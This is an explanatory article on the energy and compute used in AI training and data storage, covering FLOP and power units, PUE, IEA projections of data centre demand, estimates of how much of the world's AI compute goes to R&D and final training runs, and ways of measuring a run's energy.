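# The energy used by AI training and data storage, and its place in computing budgets

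## Computing budgets, training and storage: the basic quantities

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the process with the next batch. Training takes place in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. It needs processors to do the arithmetic and storage systems to hold the examples, the intermediate results and the finished model. Computation and storage both use equipment and electricity that could be used for something else.

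The amount of energy that AI training and data storage use matters to anyone who has to ration compute, which means both computing capacity and the amount of calculation done with it. A company has to choose between training its next model and serving its present customers. A national computing centre may have climate scientists and AI researchers waiting in the same queue. Saving energy could help both, though some claim that it also makes results harder to reproduce and models harder to explain. Judging any of this requires understanding the units, several of which are easy to confuse.

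### One model from raw data to use

The developers of a hypothetical language model with 30 billion parameters begin by collecting text, mostly from the web, and at this stage they are mainly storing data. They then run programs that remove duplicates, spam and broken pages and split the remaining text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. This cleaning is computation, usually done on ordinary processors, but it also adds to the stored data because developers tend to keep both the raw and the cleaned versions. If they end up with 5.8 trillion tokens, at about four bytes of text per token, the cleaned text takes up about 23 terabytes, which would fit on one or two hard drives. The raw collection may be many times larger.

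The developers next train small versions of the model to compare mixtures of data, designs and settings, and many of these attempts fail. In the final training run, the full-sized model works through all 5.8 trillion tokens and then through smaller sets of examples that shape how it answers (fine-tuning). R&D compute is the total computation used for the experiments, the failed runs, any synthetic data (training text that another model wrote) and the final training run. A correct figure for a model's "training run" can therefore be much smaller than a correct figure for all the compute its developer used on training.

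During the final run, the machines regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state, so that the developers do not lose weeks of work in a crash. A checkpoint from which training can resume holds the parameters and the running averages that the training procedure keeps for each one. In a common set-up it needs about 14 bytes per parameter, or 420 gigabytes for this model. Hourly checkpoints over 30 days would take up roughly 300 terabytes, thirteen times the size of the training text, if the developers kept them all, but they usually delete most of them. The finished model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 60 gigabytes.

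After release, the trained model is run to produce outputs, which is called inference. Its parameters no longer change. Inference is again mostly computation, though the operator may keep logs of users' prompts and the model's outputs.

### Counting the calculation

The unit for training is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (an addition, say, or a multiplication) on decimal numbers. A standard approximation for language models is six FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six run the model forward, and the other four work out how each parameter should change. For the imaginary model:

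6 × 30 billion parameters × 5.8 trillion tokens ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Inference will therefore have used as much compute as the final training run once the model has processed about 17 trillion tokens, three times the number in its training text. A model can reach that total if it is popular enough.

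FLOP measure an amount of work, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The two are often confused because their abbreviations are nearly the same. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Because data centres hold many kinds of chip, analysts often express their combined capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100, so a chip with two and a half times that speed counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

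No job runs at peak speed for long, because chips have to wait for data from memory and for results from other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves. At a utilisation of 40%, 1,000 H100s together perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so the imaginary model's final training run takes 2.6 million seconds, or 30 days.

Public computing centres usually keep their accounts in node-hours instead. A node-hour is the use of one node, or server, of a supercomputer for one hour. If the 1,000 chips sit eight to a server, the run occupies 125 servers for 720 hours and uses 90,000 node-hours. Node-hours on different machines are not directly comparable, because a node on another machine may hold four AI chips, or none.

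### Power, energy and the rest of the building

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, in watt-hours. An H100 in its most common version can draw up to 700 watts, so for the 30-day run:

1,000 chips × 700 watts = 0.7 megawatts of power

0.7 megawatts × 720 hours = 504 megawatt-hours of energy

If the developers had used half as many chips for twice as long, they would have needed half the power but the same energy. The difference between power and energy matters in practice because a site must be able to supply the highest power it will need, whatever its average. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and projections, the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. On-site batteries can smooth these swings,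 but they do not reduce the energy that the calculation needs.

The 504 megawatt-hours cover only the chips and assume that they draw their maximum power throughout. A server also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. If each of the 125 servers draws 10 kilowatts in total, the computing equipment uses 900 megawatt-hours. The industry measures the building's energy overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. At a PUE of 1.2, the run uses 1,080 megawatt-hours, more than twice the figure for the chips.

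Cooling is the main overhead. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) puts its share of a data centre's electricity at about 7% for efficient "hyperscale" sites, the very large ones that cloud companies run, and over 30% for less efficient sites that ordinary firms keep for their own use. With no other overhead, those shares would correspond to PUEs of about 1.08 and 1.43. Servers use around 60% of the electricity on average, and storage systems about 5%.

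PUE measures the building's energy efficiency and doesn't measure how efficiently the computers in it work, so it can get worse even when total energy use falls. Suppose the equipment uses 100 units of energy and the overhead is 20, for a PUE of 1.2. If new servers do the same work with 80 units and the overhead stays at 20, the total falls from 120 to 100, but the PUE worsens to 1.25.

H100-equivalents have a related weakness because they measure computing capacity but not electricity use. A newer chip that draws 1,000 watts and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents uses 400 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 for the H100 itself. In this example, energy efficiency, meaning useful output per unit of energy, has improved if the output is FLOP at peak speed. It may not have improved per trained model or per answered question, so the output has to be specified in any claim about efficiency.

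### What a budget limits

A computing budget can limit machine time, electrical power or money, and the same saving has a different value under each.

Limits on machine time count node-hours or chip-hours. Suppose the operator of the 125 servers lowers the chips' power setting, so that each server draws 20% less power and the job takes 10% longer. Energy use falls by 12%, because 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. But the job now uses 99,000 node-hours instead of 90,000, which leaves a researcher with a fixed allocation 9,000 fewer node-hours for other work.

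A site's connection to the grid usually sets its power limit, which is measured in megawatts. A site with 100 megawatts and a PUE of 1.2 has about 83 megawatts for computing equipment, enough for some 67,000 chips in servers like those above. If the operator lowers the PUE to 1.1 and uses the freed power to run about 6,000 more chips, the site becomes more energy-efficient but uses as much electricity as before.

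Suppose that chips rent for $2 an hour and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The imaginary run then costs $1.44 million in rent, and the 1,080 megawatt-hours of electricity it uses are worth about $86,000, or 6% of the rent. At similar prices, someone limited only by money saves much more by finishing sooner than by using less electricity.

Limits on machines, electricity and money all currently constrain computing somewhere. The IEA reported in April 2026 that high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, was scarce and would probably remain so through at least the end of 2027, which restricts the supply of machines. Slow grid connections have pushed American developers towards building their own gas-fired generators on site. The capital expenditure of five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was expected to rise a further 75% in 2026, according to the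 IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Even so, data centre construction has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets and depends increasingly on capital markets.

The limits a user faces depend largely on who owns the machines. A commercial AI data centre belongs to a company that trains models there, runs them for customers or rents out the capacity. Managers divide the capacity between these uses, mostly out of public view, and can buy more if they have the money and electricity. A public supercomputing centre is government-funded and serves many sciences. Researchers typically apply for an allocation in node-hours, committees judge the applications, and the jobs wait in a queue. The machine stays the same size for years at a time, and the centre usually pays for the electricity, so researchers are limited by machine time and hardly notice the energy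 they use.

Commercial data centres are also getting much larger. According to the IEA (2025), a hyperscale data centre in 2025 used the same amount of electricity as 100,000 households. The largest one then under construction would use the same amount as 2 million households, and the largest announced would use the same amount as 5 million.

### World totals and projections

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's April 2026 estimate. (A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours, so the imaginary training run would use about two millionths of this.) Data centre consumption grew by 17% from 2024, and consumption at AI-focused data centres by about 50%, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres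 accounted for 1.7% of the total.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) published its latest long-range projection in the *World Energy Outlook 2026* on 19 November 2026. In the scenario presented in the IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), data centres use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), about twice the present level. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, names AI as the main reason for the accompanying increase in emissions. The scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if these are not yet in force, and leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them (Evans, *IEA*, Carbon Brief, 2026).

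The IEA's projection of data centre electricity use in 2030 has been fairly steady. The 2025 projection was 945 terawatt-hours, the April 2026 one was 950, and the current one is about 1,000. That steadiness is not a strong reason for confidence, because the agency acknowledges substantial uncertainty even about what data centres consume today, and it based its 2025 projections mainly on how many servers the industry expected to ship. For 2035, its alternative cases ranged from around 700 terawatt-hours, if people adopt AI more slowly than expected and local bottlenecks delay construction, to more than 1,700, if adoption and construction both go faster.

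The efficiency of AI and the ways people use it are both changing quickly. According to the IEA, the energy an AI system needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. But generating video, reasoning at length or working as an agent (carrying out a task in many steps) can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer, and a thousandfold increase offsets three years of tenfold annual improvement.

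News reports often give the scale of AI in gigawatts. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) cites 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running continuously at that capacity, they would use 438 terawatt-hours in a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. But the 50 gigawatts is planned capacity, not measured consumption. Operators fill their buildings with servers gradually, and they often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first.

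An "AI-focused data centre" is a facility that its owner has designed and equipped for AI work. Its electricity total covers training and everything else in the building, including cooling, storage and inference for millions of users. The same chips can be used for training one week and inference the next. Some AI work runs in conventional data centres and is not counted in this category.

The IEA expects consumption at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, while the total for all data centres rises by 465 terawatt-hours. Tripling adds twice the starting amount, so unless consumption at other data centres falls, the AI-focused ones used at most about 230 terawatt-hours in 2025, just under half of the total. Training accounts for some of that, but its share cannot be worked out from the 50% growth in 2025, because a surge in inference would have produced the same figure.

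## How much of the world's AI computing goes to training

Final training runs probably take a few per cent of the world's AI compute. All R&D compute, which also includes experiments, failed runs and synthetic data, takes roughly four to ten times as much. Both are called "training", and it is often unclear which one a published figure covers.

Nobody measures either share directly, so an estimate has to combine four quantities: the number of AI chips running worldwide, the fraction of those chips that leading developers use, the fraction of that use that goes to R&D, and the fraction of R&D that goes to final runs. The best figures for the first two are for the end of 2025, and those for the other two cover various periods from 2024 onwards.

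### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates the world's stock of AI computing from chip sales. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of these, and Google had about 3.7 million in chips it designs itself.

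Epoch calculates H100-equivalents from chips' peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 reaches nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, about twice its 16-bit speed. Amazon's Trainium2 chip reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁵, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A chip designed to favour 8-bit arithmetic scores slightly higher on this scale than it would on one based on 16-bit speeds.

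Some of the 20 million were not yet running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install them, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But chipmakers may record a sale well before the chips reach a data centre, for example when they sell to a server manufacturer. If the delay from sale to operation is three months, the chips running at the end of December were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it is six months, about 12 million were running. The difference is this large because the world's stock tripled during 2025.

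### What five leading developers use

Epoch has also estimated how much compute five developers of leading models use for research, training and inference together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figures for power capacity |
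| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, and a rough guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its known data centres |

OpenAI's computing capacity is the best documented. The company has disclosed 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch assumes that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales, allowing for installation time. An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, needs about 1,450 watts. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, or about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. With three chips of the older generation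 for every two of the newer, a megawatt supports about 945 H100-equivalents. OpenAI also has some even older chips, which lower its average slightly.

Epoch thinks the 1.9 gigawatts probably do not include cooling, but it gives a 10% chance that they do, in which case OpenAI has fewer chips than estimated. As a check, Epoch also estimated the number of chips from OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time suggests 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, close to the 1.74 million estimated from the power figures.

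The figures for Anthropic are less consistent. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Much of Anthropic's capacity may have come online late in the year, or its chips may be cheaper, since Amazon and Google design many of them in-house. OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity, so Epoch gives the estimate a wide range.

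Google DeepMind's computing is hard to estimate because Google owns far more chips than its AI laboratory uses. Epoch starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents and estimates that 69% of them, or 3.4 million, were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine learning compute serves its cloud business. Some of that half runs DeepMind's models for paying companies. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which makes 46% of the whole, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. It considers any share from a third to two-thirds plausible. Similarly, around half of Meta's AI compute probably goes to recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements for each user.

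The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's running stock if 16 million were running and 51% if 12 million were. It is 31% of the 20 million sold, but that total includes chips that were not yet running. Much of the rest of the running compute probably goes to smaller language-model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, recommender systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

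### R&D against inference

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch, after R&D had received the larger share in 2024. Of the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2025, about $8 billion went to R&D.

Anthropic has spent a larger share of its compute budget on R&D. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of 60 to 40. Epoch derived the inference figure from Anthropic's revenue of about $4.5 billion and its reported gross margin of 40%. That margin leaves 60% of revenue as the cost of serving customers, and Epoch treats all of that cost as compute.

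Better evidence came on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The company's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of this went to R&D, and that Anthropic estimated that less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers. That estimate depends on how the company apportions the cost of chips that do both jobs.

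The filing is also consistent with the earlier press reports of $6.8 billion for all of 2025. Compute and infrastructure expense was $4.381 billion in the first nine months, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors. Anthropic would have had to spend about $2.4 billion in the last quarter to reach the reported total. That is believable because it had spent about $2 billion in the quarter before and was growing fast.

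Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters of 2025, so R&D took 79% of the total. Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half of the year, so R&D took 95%. Both companies had little revenue and presumably few customers for their size, so their spending is a poor guide to how OpenAI or Google divides its computing.

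Almost no comparable data is public for the other three large developers, DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch infers from Google's research expenses that DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100-equivalents for R&D, about 63% of its estimated total, but calls this evidence weak. A range of one-half to two-thirds for the five developers together therefore has direct support from data on OpenAI and Anthropic, weak support from the DeepMind estimate, and none from data on Meta or SpaceXAI.

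All of these splits describe spending or rough allocations, and a dollar does not always buy the same amount of computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter. The company said this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If short-term compute cost twice as much per chip-hour, it would have supplied only about a third of the computing. If a company uses its expensive chips mainly to serve customers and its cheap ones mainly for research, R&D's share of spending will understate its share of computing, and the opposite arrangement will overstate it.

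A developer's R&D share also depends on whether its total includes computing that other companies use to run its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips, which Epoch leaves out of OpenAI's total. Including them could raise that total by as much as 25%. A 25% increase would lower OpenAI's R&D share from 50% to 40%, with no change in how much R&D it did. Epoch does include other companies' inference in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it.

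### Final training runs within R&D

Most spending on R&D compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' total R&D compute spending with the cost of those runs. The runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

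| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their share documents. The cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu first listed the models that each Chinese company released in a one-year period starting three months after the spending period began, because developers pay for a model's training some time before its release. They then took the FLOP that each model needed and converted them into money:

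cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The division gives the number of chip-hours. The calculation uses the H800's peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The H800 is the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Utilisation was 15% to 35% for most training, and the assumed prices were $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

Estimates vary widely across those ranges. The final training run of the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model from the previous section needs 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, the run takes about 830,000 chip-hours and costs $1.3 million. At 15% and $3.00, it takes 1.9 million chip-hours and costs $5.8 million. Denain and Wu therefore repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values drawn from the ranges, and reported the median.

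Reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty. In this late stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure reinforces the successful ones. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, and it uses less of the chips' arithmetic capacity than the rest of training. The article's main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage, while its appendix gives 1% to 10%. At the lower values, the same number of FLOP takes more chip-hours, which raises the estimated cost of final runs and their share of R&D.

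MiniMax's high figure depends heavily on one product, a video generator called Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not publish enough about it for a firm estimate, so Denain and Wu could say only that its training probably cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure is too low because Denain and Wu removed the video models' final runs from the numerator but could not remove the related experiments from the denominator. Z.ai's 12.3% is probably too high, because its total covers only fees for outside computing services and omits any research on its own machines.

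Final training runs can take up a small share of a large developer's computing. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents doing R&D at the end of 2025. A final run that used 100,000 of them for three months would take less than 3% of their yearly capacity. Several such runs would still leave most of the capacity for trying out ideas.

A company that trails the leaders might need fewer experiments because it can copy what has already worked, in which case final runs would take a larger share of its R&D. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. A more serious limitation here is that OpenAI is the only one of the three among the five companies whose compute Epoch estimated, and its figure dates from 2024. If followers do need fewer experiments, the other four companies in Epoch's group probably resemble OpenAI more than MiniMax, and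 the low end of the range is the better guess.

### The estimate, worked through

The share of the world's AI compute that the five developers used at the end of 2025 was

6.1 million ÷ 16 million = 38%

With one-half to two-thirds of that going to R&D, their R&D took

38% × 1/2 = 19% to 38% × 2/3 ≈ 26%

Final runs were 10% to 23% of R&D, so they took

19% × 10% ≈ 2% to 26% × 23% ≈ 6%

Changing one assumption at a time gives an idea of how firm these figures are.

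| Assumption | The five developers' R&D | Their final runs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 19–26% | 2–6% |
| Only 12 million H100-equivalents running | 26–34% | 3–8% |
| All five developers at the bottom of their ranges | 13–18% | 1–4% |
| All five at the top of their ranges | 27–37% | 3–8% |
| Final runs at most 12.3% of R&D, as at Z.ai | 19–26% | 2–3% |

The third and fourth rows are outer limits, because it is unlikely that all five estimates are wrong by so much in the same direction. The final runs are at most 8% in every row. They reach 11% only if the calculation combines the top of every developer's range, the smaller world stock and MiniMax's share of final runs.

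The share of compute that the three less documented developers use for R&D could also change the result. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has estimated that DeepMind's training, presumably including research, took around 40% of all Google's compute. That would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of Epoch's median estimate of DeepMind's total compute. If R&D took 80% of compute at all five developers, it would account for 31% of the world total, and final training runs would account for 3% to 7%.

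Spending is a reasonable stand-in for who occupies the world's AI chips, as long as each chip-hour costs about the same. It understates final runs' share of the calculation because, as Denain and Wu point out, final runs keep chips busier than experiments do and so perform more FLOP per dollar. If final runs achieve 35% utilisation and other R&D 20%, final runs that take 10% of the spending perform 16% of the FLOP, and those that take 23% perform 34%. This difference matters less in a comparison with the world stock, which measures capacity, because a chip that sits waiting during an experiment is still unavailable to anyone else.

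The largest gap is the 62% of the running stock outside the five developers. It includes chips in public supercomputers and chips that other companies use to train models. Meta, for example, trains recommender systems on thousands of chips. The 19% to 26% is therefore a minimum for the world's R&D compute, given the assumptions behind it. If a quarter of the remaining compute also went to developing models, the world total would be around 35% to 41%. Nobody has published a figure for that share, which could easily be a tenth or a half.

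The share of AI computing that goes to training will have changed since the end of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2026 was more than four times that of the same period in 2025. At the end of 2025, the two companies together used about 18% of the world's running AI computing capacity. If their compute quadrupled in 2026 while the world's tripled, as in an illustration by Epoch, they would now use about 24%. That would also raise the shares going to R&D and final training runs, unless the companies moved capacity to inference.

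### Does inference already take two-thirds?

A common claim is that inference now accounts for two-thirds of AI computing, which would leave a third for training of every kind. The consultancy Deloitte, for example, forecast in late 2025 that inference would reach about two-thirds in 2026, up from half in 2025. The forecast covers the industry as a whole and does not measure how any particular developer uses its machines.

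The available evidence suggests that the forecast of two-thirds for inference in 2026 is too high for the leading developers. Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and 40% of Anthropic's compute spending. At Anthropic, it took under a third in the first half of 2026, even though the company's revenue had grown fourteenfold in twelve months.

The claim could be true for the world as a whole. The five developers' R&D takes 19% to 26% of all AI compute, so R&D by everyone else would have to add another 8 to 14 percentage points to bring the world total to one-third. They would have to devote between 13% and 23% of their own compute to developing models. That is quite possible for companies that mostly run recommender systems or other people's models, but it is an assumption about the least documented part of the industry.

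Different meanings of "inference" could also reconcile the figures. A developer's accounts classify computing by its purpose, while someone who designs or sells chips may care more about the type of calculation. The two differ because a good deal of R&D consists of running models to produce text, both for synthetic data and for reinforcement learning. If a developer uses half its compute to serve customers and half for R&D, and a third of the R&D compute generates such text, then two-thirds of its compute is inference by type, but only half is inference by purpose. Both figures are correct, but only the second helps a manager decide how to divide compute between research and customers.

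### From compute to electricity

The same estimates can be used to roughly calculate electricity use. OpenAI's computing equipment needs about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If the other developers' fleets are similar, the five developers were using 3.4 to 4.6 gigawatts of equipment for R&D at the end of 2025. Running that equipment at full power for a year, with a PUE of 1.2, would use 36 to 48 terawatt-hours, of which final runs would account for about 4 to 11 terawatt-hours. All the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025.

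The true amounts are probably lower, because equipment seldom draws its full rated power and chips sitting idle between experiments draw much less. Final runs may also use less electricity than their share of compute implies if developers run them on the newest chips, since a GB200 uses just over half as much power as an H100 per H100-equivalent of computing capacity.

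## How the energy of a training run is measured

Developers can measure the energy of a training run by reading meters while it is under way. Everyone else has to estimate it from the amount of computation, the hardware and the building that houses it. Developers often publish estimates too, because they can't recover power readings afterwards unless someone saved them at the time. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (Fischetti, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires documentation of the energy used to train general-purpose models.

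### Estimating energy from the calculation

The standard estimate multiplies the chips' running time by their power and adds the building's overhead:

energy = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × power per chip × PUE

The division gives the running time of all the chips added together, in chip-seconds. The power per chip has to include the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server. If the developer has published the number of chip-hours, that number can replace the division, so there is no need to guess the utilisation.

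The Arabic language model Noor is a convenient example because Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, give nearly every quantity in the formula. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the French company LightOn trained four versions, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on 150 billion tokens. The paper does not date the training, but it describes the project as still going on, so the training probably took place around 2022. For the largest version:

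6 × 13 billion parameters × 150 billion tokens = 1.17 × 10²² FLOP

The developers used A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100, and observed about 100 trillion FLOP per second on each. That is a utilisation of 32%, since an A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 312 trillion FLOP per second. At the observed speed, the run took 117 million chip-seconds, or 32,500 chip-hours. At the A100's rated maximum of 400 watts, the chips used 13 megawatt-hours.

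The paper's own figure for this model is 22.9 megawatt-hours. The whole difference comes from ordinary processors and the building. Each server holds eight A100s and two ordinary processors rated at 280 watts each, which adds 70 watts per A100. The data centre's PUE of 1.5 accounts for the building's share.

| Equipment counted | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A100 chips | 32,500 hours × 400 watts | 13.0 megawatt-hours |
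| A100 chips and ordinary processors | 32,500 hours × 470 watts | 15.3 megawatt-hours |
| The same, with the building's overhead | 15.3 megawatt-hours × 1.5 | 22.9 megawatt-hours |

The figure of 22.9 megawatt-hours is still an estimate. It is probably too high for the chips, because it is based on every chip drawing its rated maximum power throughout, but it omits the energy used by memory, fans and network equipment. The paper gives no meter reading that would show which error is larger.

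Small errors in the inputs also affect the result. Lakim and colleagues ran their early experiments on MeluXina, a supercomputer in Luxembourg whose servers have two of the same processors for only four A100s, so each A100's share of the processors' power is 140 watts. But the paper's figure of 10.7 megawatt-hours for 16,800 chip-hours is consistent with a share of 70 watts, and 140 watts would give 12.2 megawatt-hours.

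A less obvious mistake is to use the wrong figure for a chip's achieved speed. The figure of 100 trillion FLOP per second includes only the calculations that the six-FLOP rule covers. The chips actually performed closer to 150 trillion per second, presumably because training software often recalculates intermediate results to save memory. Using 150 trillion in the formula would give 21,700 chip-hours, a third too few.

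### Rated power and actual power

Estimates commonly use the hardware manufacturer's rated maximum power, as Meta does for its Llama models. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested how much this differs from actual power use for servers with eight H100s. They used five-minute measurements from one such server at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and readings taken about every two seconds that the company Sustainable Metal Cloud had published for jobs on up to 64 servers. The data covered nine training jobs, including ones for language models and image classifiers.

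Nvidia rates the whole server at 10.2 kilowatts. The Brookhaven server drew 1.8 kilowatts when idle and 8.4 kilowatts in a stress test designed to load all its processors fully. The most demanding training job averaged 7.8 kilowatts, or 76% of the rating.

Estimates based on the rated power of the eight H100s, 5.6 kilowatts in total, had an average error of 27%, compared with 37% for estimates based on the rated power of the whole server. For the most demanding job, the chips' rating was 28% too low because it left out the rest of the server, and the server's rating was 31% too high because the components never all draw their maximum power at once.

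Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a curve to the measurements:

server power = idle power + c × log(x) ÷ (5.11 + log(x))

Here x is the number of FLOP that each server performs in one training step, and c is 6.89 kilowatts for language models and 6.28 for image classifiers. Power rises quickly from its idle level, then flattens as the server gets busier. The curve's average error was 11% on the jobs used to fit it and 5% on four others.

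The fit works for well-tuned training. The researchers left out one image-classification job that drew just 4.6 kilowatts. Its chips were only 36% busy, apparently because they were often waiting for data from memory. Much of a developer's R&D compute goes to experiments that may resemble this job more than a polished final run. The largest job used only 512 chips, whereas commercial runs use tens of thousands.

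Even so, the correction is large enough to matter. Training the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model described earlier took 125 servers 720 hours, at an assumed 10 kilowatts each. At 7.8 kilowatts, the computing equipment would use about 700 megawatt-hours instead of 900. For 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, Newkirk and colleagues estimated 49 gigawatt-hours with their curve and 68 with the server's rated power. Both totals may be slightly high, because the researchers added 10% for power-conversion losses on top of a PUE that should already include them, but this barely changes the gap between the totals.

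The same calculation on the same chip can also need different amounts of power depending on the input data. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) describes tests on H100s and their successor, the H200, in which changing only the input data shifted a chip's power by up to 100 watts. Random numbers make transistors switch more often than constant ones do. A fixed amount of energy per FLOP is therefore an approximation even for a single chip.

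### What each instrument records

Measurement replaces these assumptions with readings, but each instrument covers a different part of the data centre.

| Instrument | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor on an AI chip | The chip, its memory and nearby circuits | Ordinary processors, fans, network, building |
| Counter in an ordinary processor | The processor, sometimes with its memory | AI chips and the rest of the server |
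| Server's power meter | Everything inside the server | Network switches, separate storage, building |
| Metered rack sockets | Each device plugged in, including switches and storage | Cooling and power losses elsewhere in the building |
| Facility meter | All electricity that enters the data centre | The division between jobs |

Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato (2026), in *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures*, combined all five at a research data centre in Trieste for 28 days. They collected readings every second from about 70 servers and every 30 seconds from the racks and the facility. In one set of tests, a server with eight H100s ran three language models for simulated users. The whole facility used 2.4 to 4.6 times as much energy for these tests as the sensors on the active chips recorded. Between 34% and 40% of the server's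 energy went to fans, memory, internal connections and other parts that the researchers could not measure separately.

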